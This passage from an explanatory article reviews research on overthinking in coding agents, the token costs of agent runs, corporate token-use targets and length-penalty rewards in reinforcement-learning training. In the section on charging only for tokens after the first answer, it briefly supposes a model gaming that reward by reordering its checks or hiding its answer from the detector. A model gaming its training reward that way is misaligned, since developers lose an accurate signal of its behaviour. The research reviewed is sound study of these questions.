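Some agents make the opposite mistake and reason about what a command would do when they could run it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines this in about 4,000 trajectories of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. It defines overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning at the expense of feedback from the environment.

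The overthinking score runs from 0 to 10. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assigns it after reading the trajectory without being told whether the fix worked. It looks for three behaviours: planning repeatedly without carrying out the plans, issuing several dependent actions without waiting for the first result, and ending the task without checking the work. Scores up to 3 mean that the agent consistently waits for feedback, and scores of 8 or more mean that it relies entirely on its own reasoning. Claude's scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts, but the comparison covered only 20 trajectories.

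Models with higher overthinking scores resolved fewer issues. This does not show that deliberation caused the failures, because small models tended to score higher and also to be weaker programmers. A comparison within one model is more informative. OpenAI's o1 resolved 21.0 percent of issues at low effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it resolved 27.3 percent. The two runs cost $800 in total, compared with $1,400 for one run at high effort, which resolved 29.1 percent.

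Cuadron and colleagues report that o1 scored 35 percent higher for overthinking at low effort than at high effort, although it reasons less at low effort. However, the averages they give, 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort, differ by only 14 percent. They call the difference statistically significant, but the scores had a standard deviation of about 3. With 500 runs at each setting, one for every issue in the benchmark, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The result suggests that more reasoning did not increase this kind of overthinking, but it is weaker evidence that more reasoning reduced it.

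An agent can use few tokens and still get a high overthinking score, because the score measures whether the agent seeks feedback. An agent that edits one line, declares the bug fixed and stops without running a test uses few tokens and scores 10. One that reasons at length before each command but waits for every result can score 0. The judge could not have counted o1's reasoning tokens, because the trajectories contain only visible behaviour.

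The score also ignores most redundant calls. The judge's instructions include an example in which an agent applies the same failed fix three times in a row and scores 0 because it waited for the result each time. By that standard, a coding agent could repeatedly reopen an unchanged file without counting as overthinking.

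## What do wasted steps cost in a long agent run, and who pays?

When a coding agent reopens an unchanged file, the file's text enters the prompt a second time, and the model reads both copies again on every later turn. In a 20-turn run where each tool call returns 2,000 tokens, the output of call 5 is in the prompt for the 15 turns that follow, which adds up to 30,000 input tokens. Providers reduce this cost by caching the results of processing text and charging less when the same text comes up again, often a tenth of the normal input price. Reading the output of call 5 once at full price and 14 times at a tenth costs as much as 4,800 uncached tokens (2,000 + 14 × 200). Anthropic charges a quarter more than the input price to write text to its five-minute cache, which raises the figure to 5,300.

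Over a whole run of n turns, the model reads 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens of tool output. Leaving out the surcharge for cache writes, the totals are:

| Turns | Tool output read, in tokens | Cost with caching, in uncached tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90,000 | 25,200 |
| 20 | 380,000 | 72,200 |
| 40 | 1,560,000 | 226,200 |
| 80 | 6,320,000 | 774,200 |

Extending an agent run from 20 to 40 turns roughly quadruples the input tokens and triples the cost. Caching makes long runs much cheaper, but their cost still grows faster than their length.

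A needless call also adds a turn, in which the model rereads everything that came before. In the 20-turn run, if call 5 is needless, it adds 4,800 tokens for its own output and 800 for rereading the four earlier outputs. If call 19 is needless, it adds only 2,000 tokens for its output, which the model reads once, but 3,600 for rereading the 18 earlier ones. Both total 5,600, so when outputs are the same size, the timing of a needless call doesn't change the total. These figures exclude the system prompt and tool descriptions, which the model also rereads on each turn.

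### What the expensive runs contain

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' token use and cost on SWE-bench Verified. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted each of its 500 tasks four times with the same open-source agent software, for a total of 16,000 runs. An average task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem. Input made up most of the tokens and most of the cost, even with caching. For Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work, including those in which the agent wrote code.

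On average, a model's most expensive run on a task cost about twice as much as its cheapest. Bai and colleagues also report that runs on the same task can differ by up to 30 times. The first figure is an average over 500 tasks, while the second is the most extreme case, and the paper does not specify whether the two runs in that case came from the same model. Someone planning a budget should expect a factor of two on an ordinary task, and set a cap in case the difference is much larger. Four runs will also tend to understate the spread a user would see over hundreds.

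The researchers ranked each model's four runs on each task by cost to see whether the more expensive runs achieved more. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell among the runs that used the most. Comparing runs on the same task matters because hard tasks cost more and agents fail them more often. The comparison still doesn't prove that the extra spending was harmful or that agents could have stopped earlier without losing accuracy. An agent that has misunderstood a bug keeps working on it, so failure can cause the high cost.

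The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Some of these were surely necessary, since an agent may need to recheck a file after changing it. But on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and edited files less often and repeated these actions less. For several of the more expensive models, about half of all file actions were repeats. Across all tasks, Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

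Models also used more tokens on tasks they could not solve. On the 100 tasks that all eight models failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens than on the tasks that all eight solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and give up.

A buyer can't easily predict these costs. Expert estimates of how long a task would take a person were only weakly related to the number of tokens agents used on it (a rank correlation of 0.32). About 7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models were not much better at predicting their own use. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and then asked it to predict its token use without fixing anything. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was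 0.39, which corresponds to about 15 percent of the variation. Every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6 percent as much as the task itself, but those of Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

### Work that continues after the tests pass

Viewing a file again might be useful, but rewriting a program that already passes every required test is harder to justify. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave agents 100 programming-contest problems to solve in each of four languages. The agents could see all the tests and run them with one command, and they were told that no other tests mattered. The researchers later ran every intermediate version of each program to find the first one that passed.

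In Python, Google's Gemma 4 reached a passing solution after a median of 1,820 tokens and then wrote another 3,628. In Rust, it wrote 2,026 tokens before its first passing solution and 7,312 after. Qwen3.6 wrote about 300 tokens after its first passing Python solution and GLM-5.2 wrote just over 100, including those used to run the tests and report that the task was finished.

Gemma often had no sign that it had succeeded, because it rewrote its programs without running the tests. But even after it had seen every test pass, it went on for hundreds to thousands of tokens, while the other two stopped within a hundred. On one problem, Gemma had a correct Python program on its second turn, kept revising it until time ran out, and never submitted it. On another, it broke a passing program while trying to speed it up in case it was too slow, then submitted a faulty version.

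On the same problems, agents also wrote 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml, a less common programming language, as in Python. Accuracy was about the same in both languages for every model except Gemma. Many of Gemma's extra tokens in OCaml went to programs that did not compile. On one problem, it alternated for seven turns between exact copies of two programs that had already failed. These were short contest problems, and the detailed figures come from open models, so the amounts may not apply to the strongest agents.

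The pattern does appear in work on real software. In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, another collection of real programming tasks. The agent used an average of 3.7 million tokens per task, 98 percent of them cached input. It used about two thirds of the total after its first substantial edit, as it reread files, inspected its changes and ran tests.

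A programmer would check a fix too, so not all of this was waste. *FlowPlan* tests how much the agent could do without. Before editing a function, the agent writes down how it intends to change the function's structure. A tool then compares the edited function with that plan, so the agent knows when to stop. In one example, the ordinary agent and the FlowPlan agent both found the right file on their second model call. The ordinary agent needed 50 calls and 2.7 million tokens to finish, while the FlowPlan agent needed 17 calls and 530,000 tokens. Over 158 tasks, token use fell by 53 percent. The share of tasks solved rose from 43.0 to 46.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

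### Why fewer tokens can mean a larger bill

Sepidband and colleagues count all tokens alike, but providers do not charge for them alike. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, write the cost of a run at Anthropic's rates as

cost = p × (uncached input + 1.25 × cache writes + 0.1 × cache reads) + q × output

where p is the price of an input token and q the price of an output token. The formula reproduced most individual bills to within about one percent, though it left 8.7 percent of total spending unexplained.

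If q is five times p, as it is for Opus 4.7, FlowPlan's 53 percent saving in tokens lowers the cost by about 35 percent, because most of the tokens it removed were cheap cache reads. On a set of security bugs with Claude Sonnet 5, FlowPlan used 6 percent fewer tokens than the ordinary agent, but by the same formula its runs would have cost about 8 percent more, because it added output and cache writes.

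Weinberger and Hozez, who work at a company called PointFive, found a similar reversal in actual bills. They ran Claude Code on 103 tasks, alone and with three add-ons meant to save tokens, using three Claude models. RTK shortens the output of commands before the model reads it. RTK-ML is an extended version that also ranks search results and drops those that look less relevant. Headroom sits between the agent and Anthropic's service and rewrites the requests. Each set-up had 712 runs:

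| Set-up | Tool-output tokens | Billed cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | baseline | baseline | 96.2% |
| With RTK | −1.3% | −2.7% | 96.4% |
| With RTK-ML | −38.4% | +6.8% | 97.5% |
| With Headroom | not measured | +48.4% | 97.8% |

The increase for RTK-ML is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval is 2.8 to 11.3 percent. It has two main explanations.

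Tool output accounted for only 3.3 percent of the cost in these runs, so removing 38.4 percent of it could save about 1.3 percent of the bill. The system prompt and tool descriptions made up about three quarters of the cost, and no add-on of this kind can shorten them.

The agent also did more work when RTK-ML showed it less, averaging 4.69 turns instead of 4.46, making its first edit about one turn later, and repeating more searches. Each added turn meant rereading the whole prompt, which typically held about 26,000 cached tokens by the first edit. Rereading those cost as much as 2,600 uncached tokens, before counting anything the model wrote. The study does not isolate the effect of these observed differences, but they are enough to cancel a one percent saving.

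Tool output has little time to accumulate in a run of four or five turns. In a run of 50, it would probably make up a much larger share of the cost, so shortening it could save more. But in the long sessions that Weinberger and Hozez tested, which covered only three tasks, an earlier method related to RTK-ML raised the cost by 6.5 percent. With RTK-ML itself, the cost per completed task fell 2 percent for Haiku 4.5 but rose 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and 20 percent for Opus 4.8, with wide margins of error.

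Whether Headroom raised or lowered costs even depended on the agent. On 40 tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it lowered the estimated cost by 12.5 percent, although the runs took more than three times as long. Buyers of such a tool would have to measure its effect on cost in their own set-up.

Shortened output can also cause errors. In an early trial of RTK-ML, the agent passed search results to a command that counted them. The command received a ranked summary instead of the raw results and returned wrong counts without warning. Tool-output tokens fell by 40 percent in that trial, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 100 to 93 percent. The developers later switched off ranking wherever another program reads the output.

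### Who bears the cost?

A buyer who pays by the token pays for wasted steps, even when the run fails. A fair price for the work therefore has to include failed runs. Weinberger and Hozez include them by dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. Suppose a successful run costs $1, a failed one costs $1.50, and 60 percent succeed. A hundred runs then cost $120 and solve 60 tasks, so each solved task costs $2, half of which was spent on failed runs.

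A change that lowers the cost per attempt can raise the cost per solved task. Weinberger and Hozez had Claude Sonnet 4.6 try each of 29 programming tasks once with full background material and once with a compressed version. Compression cut the cost per attempt by 17 percent, but the model solved two tasks instead of five, so each solved task cost about twice as much. The counts are too small to establish that compression lowered the success rate.

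Under this arrangement, a provider earns more when its model uses more tokens and loses nothing directly when the extra tokens are useless, so it has little immediate reason to remove waste. This doesn't mean that providers create the waste on purpose. In their audit, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found signs of covertly lengthened output at some services, but no proof of intent. Training rewards that don't penalize length are also enough to explain overthinking. On simple questions, the models that wasted the most tokens were open ones, which anyone can run on their own machines without paying the developer.

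But competition gives providers a reason to reduce token use. Buyers care about the cost of a finished task, so a provider whose model needs half the tokens can charge more per token and still be cheaper. This pressure seems to work. Anthropic bills by the token, yet Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 matched or nearly matched the scores of earlier models with far fewer tokens. Public leaderboards that list cost per task make it easier for buyers to compare models.

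The pressure is weaker where buyers can't easily compare costs. They learn the cost of an agent's run only when it ends, one run can cost twice as much as the next, and the model's own estimate will probably be too low. A company with thousands of similar tasks can try two models and compare their average costs, but someone with a single bug to fix can't.

Other pricing schemes, such as flat subscriptions, make the provider pay for needless calls. Bai and colleagues point out that subscriptions suit chat services because a typical user consumes a limited and fairly predictable number of tokens, and that this assumption fails for agents. They expect billing by consumption to remain the most practical choice until someone can predict costs better.

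A provider could also charge only for solved tasks, which would give it a direct reason to stop its agents from rereading files and to abandon hopeless attempts early. The cost of a single run is hard to predict, but a provider that handles many tasks could probably manage this by setting its price by the average. A more serious problem is that if every task has the same price, customers will send the tasks that are expensive to solve and do the easy ones more cheaply elsewhere. Buyer and provider would also need to agree on what counts as solved. Passing tests is a clear criterion but an incomplete one, because code that passes can still be hard to maintain or contain new faults.

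### When employers treat token use as output

The people who decide how many tokens to use often neither buy nor sell them. In a company, engineers run the agents and their employer pays. Normally the employer would want them to avoid waste, but in 2026 several large companies encouraged heavy use for its own sake, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, collect press reports of it. An employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the company's top token user, and Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the hardware that processes these tokens, said in a podcast quoted by Wu and colleagues that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

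Companies pulled back within months. Meta's dashboard came down after the press reported on it. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and new features "is not there yet". Employees reportedly inflated their use to climb the rankings, though the evidence remains anecdotal. Meta has since told its engineers that it won't judge their impact by token counts. Amazon closed a usage leaderboard and called token use a "deeply flawed" measure of how well its teams use AI.

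Agarwal and colleagues tested the assumption behind these schemes at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools and had set no spending target. They matched the token use of 404 engineers with the changes to the code, called commits, that each of them made over five weeks in the summer of 2026. Their main model compares each engineer's weeks with one another:

expected tokens = exp(cᵢ + d × log(commits) + wₜ)

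Here cᵢ is the usual level of engineer i, wₜ accounts for whatever affected everyone in week t, such as the release of a new model, and d measures how strongly token use rises with commits. If tokens rose in proportion to commits, d would be 1. The estimate was 0.26, so a week with twice an engineer's usual commits used only about 20 percent more tokens. Conversely, a week with twice the usual tokens had about 10 percent more commits.

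Commits are a rough measure of work, which makes any link look weaker than it is. When Agarwal and colleagues used the number of lines changed to correct for this, d rose to 0.48, which is still far from proportional. Token use also varied widely between engineers. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, it was 39 to 240 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th, depending on how productive the weeks were.

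Up to about two fifths of all tokens did not vary with the week's commits, so at most that share of spending was unrelated to code. This spending was not necessarily wasted, since technical staff in a separate survey of JetBrains employees reported using coding agents for analysis, research, planning or other work besides coding in 89 percent of their evaluations. The token records don't show whether tokens went to a prototype that settled a design question or to an afternoon of failed attempts. If the link between spending and commits were causal, doubling an engineer's spending would produce about 10 percent more commits. But the engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the study does not show what would happen if an employer imposed a target.

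Tokens per commit is also a poor measure of efficiency, because token use rises slowly with output. An engineer who makes twice the usual number of commits in a week uses only about 1.2 times as many tokens, and so appears 40 percent more efficient (1.2 / 2 = 0.6), however sensibly they used the agent. The ratio also varies with the model. In weeks when engineers used a newly released model, they used about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits.

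Some of the variation probably comes from models rereading earlier parts of a session. The median call to a model at JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it returned. In weeks when engineers used more tokens than expected from their commits, 31 percent of calls were in sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18 percent in their other weeks. An engineer who keeps one long session open can therefore use far more tokens than a colleague who starts a new one for each task, even if they do the same work.

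Companies that want to spend less have begun to cap each employee's use. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79 percent of all tokens, so a cap would mainly affect them. But the researchers estimate that 36 percent of these users' spending was unrelated to commits, compared with just over 50 percent for the other two thirds, so a cap would cut useful work along with the waste. Agarwal and colleagues recommend first making each call cheaper, for example by caching repeated text or sending routine requests to cheaper models, and checking the result against the bill.

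## How can training put a price on reasoning length, and what goes wrong?

The simplest way to charge for length is to take a small amount off the reward of a correct answer for every token in the response. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write this rule as

R = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

where γ is the price of one token. Suppose γ is 0.00001, or a hundredth of a point per 1,000 tokens. On the easy problems that a model gets right 97 percent of the time with 300 tokens and 97.5 percent with 3,000, the short approach now earns 0.97 × 0.997 = 0.967 points on average. The long one earns 0.975 × 0.97 = 0.946, so training favours the short one.

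The same price also determines how much accuracy training will give up on harder problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* measured the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B on AIME problems at several token budgets. If every response used its whole budget, the average rewards would be:

| Token budget | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% |
| Reward at γ = 0.00001 | 0.370 | 0.446 | 0.495 | 0.491 |
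| Reward at γ = 0.0001 | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.108 | −0.112 |

With the lower penalty per token, the reward is highest at 8,000 tokens, where the model is two points less accurate than at 12,000. With a penalty ten times as large, the reward is highest at 2,000 tokens, and the model loses 18 points. A penalty that only shortens reasoning on arithmetic could therefore sharply reduce accuracy on competition mathematics, and most later designs try to avoid applying the same penalty to every problem.

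### Comparing a response with its group

GRPO already has the model write a group of responses to each question, so the group can supply the standard for length. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, added a length term to the reward. As Li and colleagues give it, the term for a correct answer is

λ × (0.5 − (ℓ − ℓmin) / (ℓmax − ℓmin))

where ℓ is the length of the response, ℓmin and ℓmax are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, and λ sets the strength. A wrong answer gets the same amount if it is negative, and zero otherwise. Suppose a group has correct answers of 500 and 1,000 tokens and wrong ones of 500 and 4,000. The correct answers gain 0.5λ and 0.36λ, the short wrong answer gains nothing, and the long wrong answer loses 0.5λ. Long failures thus cost something as well as long successes.

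Arora and Zanette (2025) charge only correct answers. Their reward for one is

R = 1 − λ × s((ℓ − ℓ̄) / σ)

where ℓ̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group, and s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) keeps the charge between 0 and λ. Li and colleagues point out a weakness in dividing by σ. On an easy question, the responses may average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 2, so a response only 4 tokens longer than average costs 0.38λ more than an average one. On a hard question with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000, a response 2,000 tokens longer than average costs just 0.16λ more.

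They tested this formula, fixed token limits and their own method, GR³, by training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps:

| Training reward | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for length | 41.0%, 12,885 tokens | 87.2%, 5,788 tokens |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 tokens | 86.5%, 1,438 tokens |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 tokens | 87.6%, 2,918 tokens |
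| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.01 | 41.4%, 9,544 tokens | 76.0%, 1,349 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette, λ = 0.2 | 41.3%, 10,412 tokens | 60.5%, 1,265 tokens |
| GR³ | 44.0%, 8,760 tokens | 88.7%, 2,405 tokens |

The fixed limits hurt performance on the hard problems. Arora and Zanette's formula instead shortened responses to the easier problems so much that accuracy fell by 11 to 27 points, while responses to the hard ones stayed long.

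Arora and Zanette's own models seem to have fared better. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested published models under one set-up, including two that appear to be Arora and Zanette's. The smaller scored 81.8 percent on MATH500 with 2,285 tokens, compared with 85.1 percent and 3,112 tokens for the model it started from. The larger used a quarter fewer tokens than its starting model and gained 2.4 points. The damage in Li and colleagues' runs may therefore depend on details such as how long training continued.

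### A budget in the prompt

L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) lets the user choose the length. The prompt states a token budget, and the reward falls as the response departs from it:

R = correctness − λ × |ℓ − budget|

A response 500 tokens under the budget is penalized as much as one 500 tokens over, so the model gains nothing by being briefer than the user asked. This matters for stability, because a plain per-token penalty keeps rewarding shorter responses, however short they get.

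In Chang and colleagues' comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter variant called L1-Max used 53 percent fewer tokens than the original DeepSeek model, and its average accuracy was 15 percent higher in relative terms. Part of that gain comes from L1's starting point, DeepScaleR, a version of the DeepSeek model that other researchers had already improved with 1,750 steps of reinforcement learning. The comparison also capped every response at 8,192 tokens, which penalizes wordy models. The original DeepSeek model scored 19.2 percent on AIME 2024 under that cap, but 30.0 percent when Li and colleagues allowed it 32,768 tokens. Some of the apparent improvement in every shortened model therefore probably comes from finishing within the cap.

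### Multiplying instead of subtracting

GR³, short for group relative reward rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

R′ = R × 1 / (1 + α × ℓ / ℓ̄)

With α at 0.33, the value Li and colleagues used for mathematics, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75. A correct answer half that length gets 0.86, and one twice that length gets 0.60. A wrong answer gets zero at any length, so the model cannot raise its reward by giving a short wrong answer.

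When answers are scored only as right or wrong, multiplying the reward by a length penalty is equivalent to penalizing length only in correct answers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. GR³'s lead over Arora and Zanette's formula on MATH500 must therefore come from other choices. GR³ divides by the average length, which doesn't shrink towards zero when the model writes similar responses. Li and colleagues also ran a short trial at the start of training to find the largest α at which a top-scoring response of average length almost never received a negative advantage.

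The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ scored 60.1 percent on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, while training without a length penalty reached 57.1 percent with 11,079. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GR³ also used fewer tokens but was slightly less accurate, scoring 41.6 percent with 7,504 tokens compared with 42.4 percent with 10,956.

Multiplication matters more in open-ended tasks, where a reward model gives graded scores rather than marking responses right or wrong. Li and colleagues reported shorter chat responses with no loss of quality, but a retest by another group found some loss. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B on instructions, writing and decision support. Training on quality alone raised its average score on three tests from 20.5 to 32.0. With GR³, the model used 33 percent fewer tokens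 than with quality-only training but scored 29.2, keeping about three quarters of the gain. A second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, kept 70 percent of its gain with a similar reduction in tokens.

Weng and colleagues traced the loss to small differences in quality. If two responses score almost the same, a length factor can push the better one below the group average, and training then discourages it. When they applied GR³ to stored groups of responses, it reversed the sign of 11.7 percent of advantages under graded scores but only 0.3 percent when they converted the scores to pass or fail. Their method, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for that group, so it can't change any sign. QGLAS kept 98 to 102 percent of the quality gain at similar compression, although its inventors ran the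 test.

### Charging only for the tail

All of these formulas count every token alike, including those that lead to the answer. Chang and colleagues charge only for tokens after the point where the model first states its final answer:

R = 1 − β × (tokens after that point) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

To find that point, a program looks for a sentence that contains the answer and either reads like a conclusion or comes just before a check. In a sample from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the first complete answer matched the final one 96 percent of the time, so the text in between rarely changed the answer. After training, the text after the first complete answer made up 14 percent of the reasoning, compared with 20 to 28 percent for five models trained with other methods to reason efficiently. Total length fell by 53 percent.

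A model could reduce the penalty without shortening its reasoning, by checking its work before it states an answer or by stating the answer in words the program doesn't recognise. Chang and colleagues found that total length also fell, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale in their 250 training steps.

Yue and colleagues describe S-GRPO in their survey. During training, this method interrupts one reasoning chain at several points and has the model answer at each, so it doesn't have to find the answer in the text. Correct answers at earlier points get a larger reward, so the model learns when it has reasoned enough.

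### How effort settings relate to these rewards

A developer fixes γ, λ or α during training, but users of commercial models choose how much reasoning they want with each request. L1 is the closest published counterpart, though it takes a number instead of a level such as "low" or "high". Developers could also train such levels by putting the level in the prompt and changing the length penalty to match. In the AIME example above, a "low" setting trained at γ = 0.0001 would favour 2,000 tokens and a "high" setting trained at γ = 0.00001 would favour 8,000.

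Companies have not disclosed whether they do it this way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, explains how to use the settings but not how OpenAI trained them. Applications can now change the reasoning level mid-conversation without losing the discount on cached input, so an agent could plan at a high level and handle routine follow-ups at a low one.

Training still needs a well-chosen penalty on reasoning length even when users can set the effort level. If training leaves repeated checks in place at every level, a user can only choose how many of them the model runs.

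### How a tiny penalty becomes a large one

The length of a response may change its reward by only a few thousandths of a point, which looks too small to do harm. But GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, and this can magnify the differences enormously. Take four correct answers under the simple rule with γ = 0.00001:

| Length | Reward | Advantage |
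|---|---|---|
| 900 tokens | 0.991 | +1.34 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.990 | +0.45 |
| 1,100 tokens | 0.989 | −0.45 |
| 1,200 tokens | 0.988 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.9895 and the standard deviation is 0.0011, so the correct 1,200-token answer, whose reward is 0.0015 below the mean, gets an advantage of −1.34. Training therefore discourages it more strongly than it would discourage a wrong answer in a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and no length penalty, where a wrong answer gets −1.

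Lowering the price doesn't help. Chang and colleagues show that when every answer in a group is correct, the price appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

A = −γ(ℓ − ℓ̄) / (γσ + ε) ≈ −(ℓ − ℓ̄) / σ

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As long as γσ is much larger than ε, halving γ or multiplying it by ten leaves the advantages the same. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that under GR³, a correct answer in such a group gets a negative advantage if it is longer than the average correct answer, however small α is.

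If the group instead has correct answers of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens and one wrong answer, the standard deviation rises to 0.43, and the correct answers get advantages of 0.580, 0.577 and 0.575. With the same length penalty, the advantage gap between the 900-token and 1,100-token answers is almost 400 times as large in the all-correct group (1.79) as in this one (0.005).

Groups in which every answer is correct are common on easy problems and rare on hard ones. Without a length penalty, these groups have no effect on training, but with even a tiny penalty they push the model strongly and constantly towards shorter text. This pressure falls mostly on easy problems, where models overthink most, but the developer can't weaken it by making the penalty smaller.

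This may explain why raising λ twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2, shortened MATH500 responses by only 6 percent in Li and colleagues' test of Arora and Zanette's formula. We would expect such a small effect if most of the pressure to shorten responses came from groups in which λ cancels. But the penalty weight doesn't always cancel. In Chang and colleagues' runs with GRPO, the lower of two weights gave 4.0 percent higher accuracy and a slightly smaller reduction in length, presumably because many groups were mixed.

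One remedy is to discard groups whose answers are all correct. Li and colleagues do this, and so does DAPO, the GRPO variant that Chang and colleagues use for their final models. DAPO with the higher price shortened responses as much in 50 steps as GRPO did in 600. Chang and colleagues attribute this speed to DAPO's separate penalty for responses that approach the token limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding groups. Discarding also removes the easiest problems from training, including those on which the model's only fault is length.

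Another remedy is to drop the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The advantages of the four correct answers then range from +0.0015 to −0.0015, and the size of the length penalty again determines how strongly training favors shorter answers.

### Training runs that collapsed

Sometimes a length penalty shortens responses so far that the model can no longer solve the problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied this kind of collapse in Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They trained it with GRPO in groups of 16 and changed only the reward. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus for brevity of up to 0.3. A wrong answer earned a length-dependent penalty with a weight β of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. They ran β = 0 twice from different random seeds and, as far as the results show, each of the others once. On MATH-500, the model scored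 88.8 percent with 5,553 tokens before training and then changed as follows:

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
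| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run that penalized the length of wrong answers collapsed, even at a penalty weight of 0.01. The first run without this penalty cut tokens by 59 percent and lost only 4.4 points of accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that length penalties on wrong answers are a primary cause of collapse, and that rewarding brevity only in correct answers is necessary for stability but not sufficient.

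The second run with β = 0 weakens the first half of that conclusion. It had no penalty on wrong answers and ended with the lowest accuracy of the five. Up to step 800, it followed nearly the same course as the run with β = 0.01. Only one of the five runs stayed stable, and if β had no effect, there would still be a 40 percent chance that the stable run was one of the two with β = 0.

The formulas are also inconsistent. As printed, the reward for a wrong answer is −β × (1 − ℓ/L), where L is the limit of 8,192 tokens. At β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 points and one of 8,000 tokens loses 0.002, so the formula penalises longer wrong answers less. The theoretical analysis instead assumes a penalty of β × ℓ, which grows with length. If the runs used the printed formula, a larger β should have slowed the shortening, and the run with β = 0.10 did collapse last.

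The results for some of the published methods that Lee and colleagues tested are no clearer. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1, regardless of length, and still fell to 55.8 percent. Another method deducts 0.3 × ℓ/L from every response, so it also penalizes wrong answers for length. It fell to 68.0 percent, with an average of 561 tokens. Both methods reward shorter correct answers, as did all five runs in the table.

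Without a length term, a group in which every answer is wrong has no effect on training. Any length term, however small, gives the group advantages of ordinary size that depend on length alone. This would explain why a weight of 0.01 could matter as much as 0.10. Lee and colleagues go further, arguing that as the lengths in such a group become more alike, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages grow without bound. But their proof uses a group of two, where the advantages are always +1 and −1, however close the lengths are. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9.

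All-correct groups work the same way, and they are probably much more common when the model starts near 89 percent accuracy. They push the model towards brevity at every value of β, so they are a likely cause of all four collapses. Lee and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the second run with β = 0.

Training shortened the collapsed model's responses so far that its reward fell. The average accuracies and lengths on MATH-500 imply a reward, excluding the fixed reward for correct formatting, of about 0.97 before training, 1.03 for the stable run and 0.76 for the collapsed run. The model may also have trouble recovering, because GRPO compares only responses that the model writes. Once it stops writing long ones, no group contains an example that would show their advantage.

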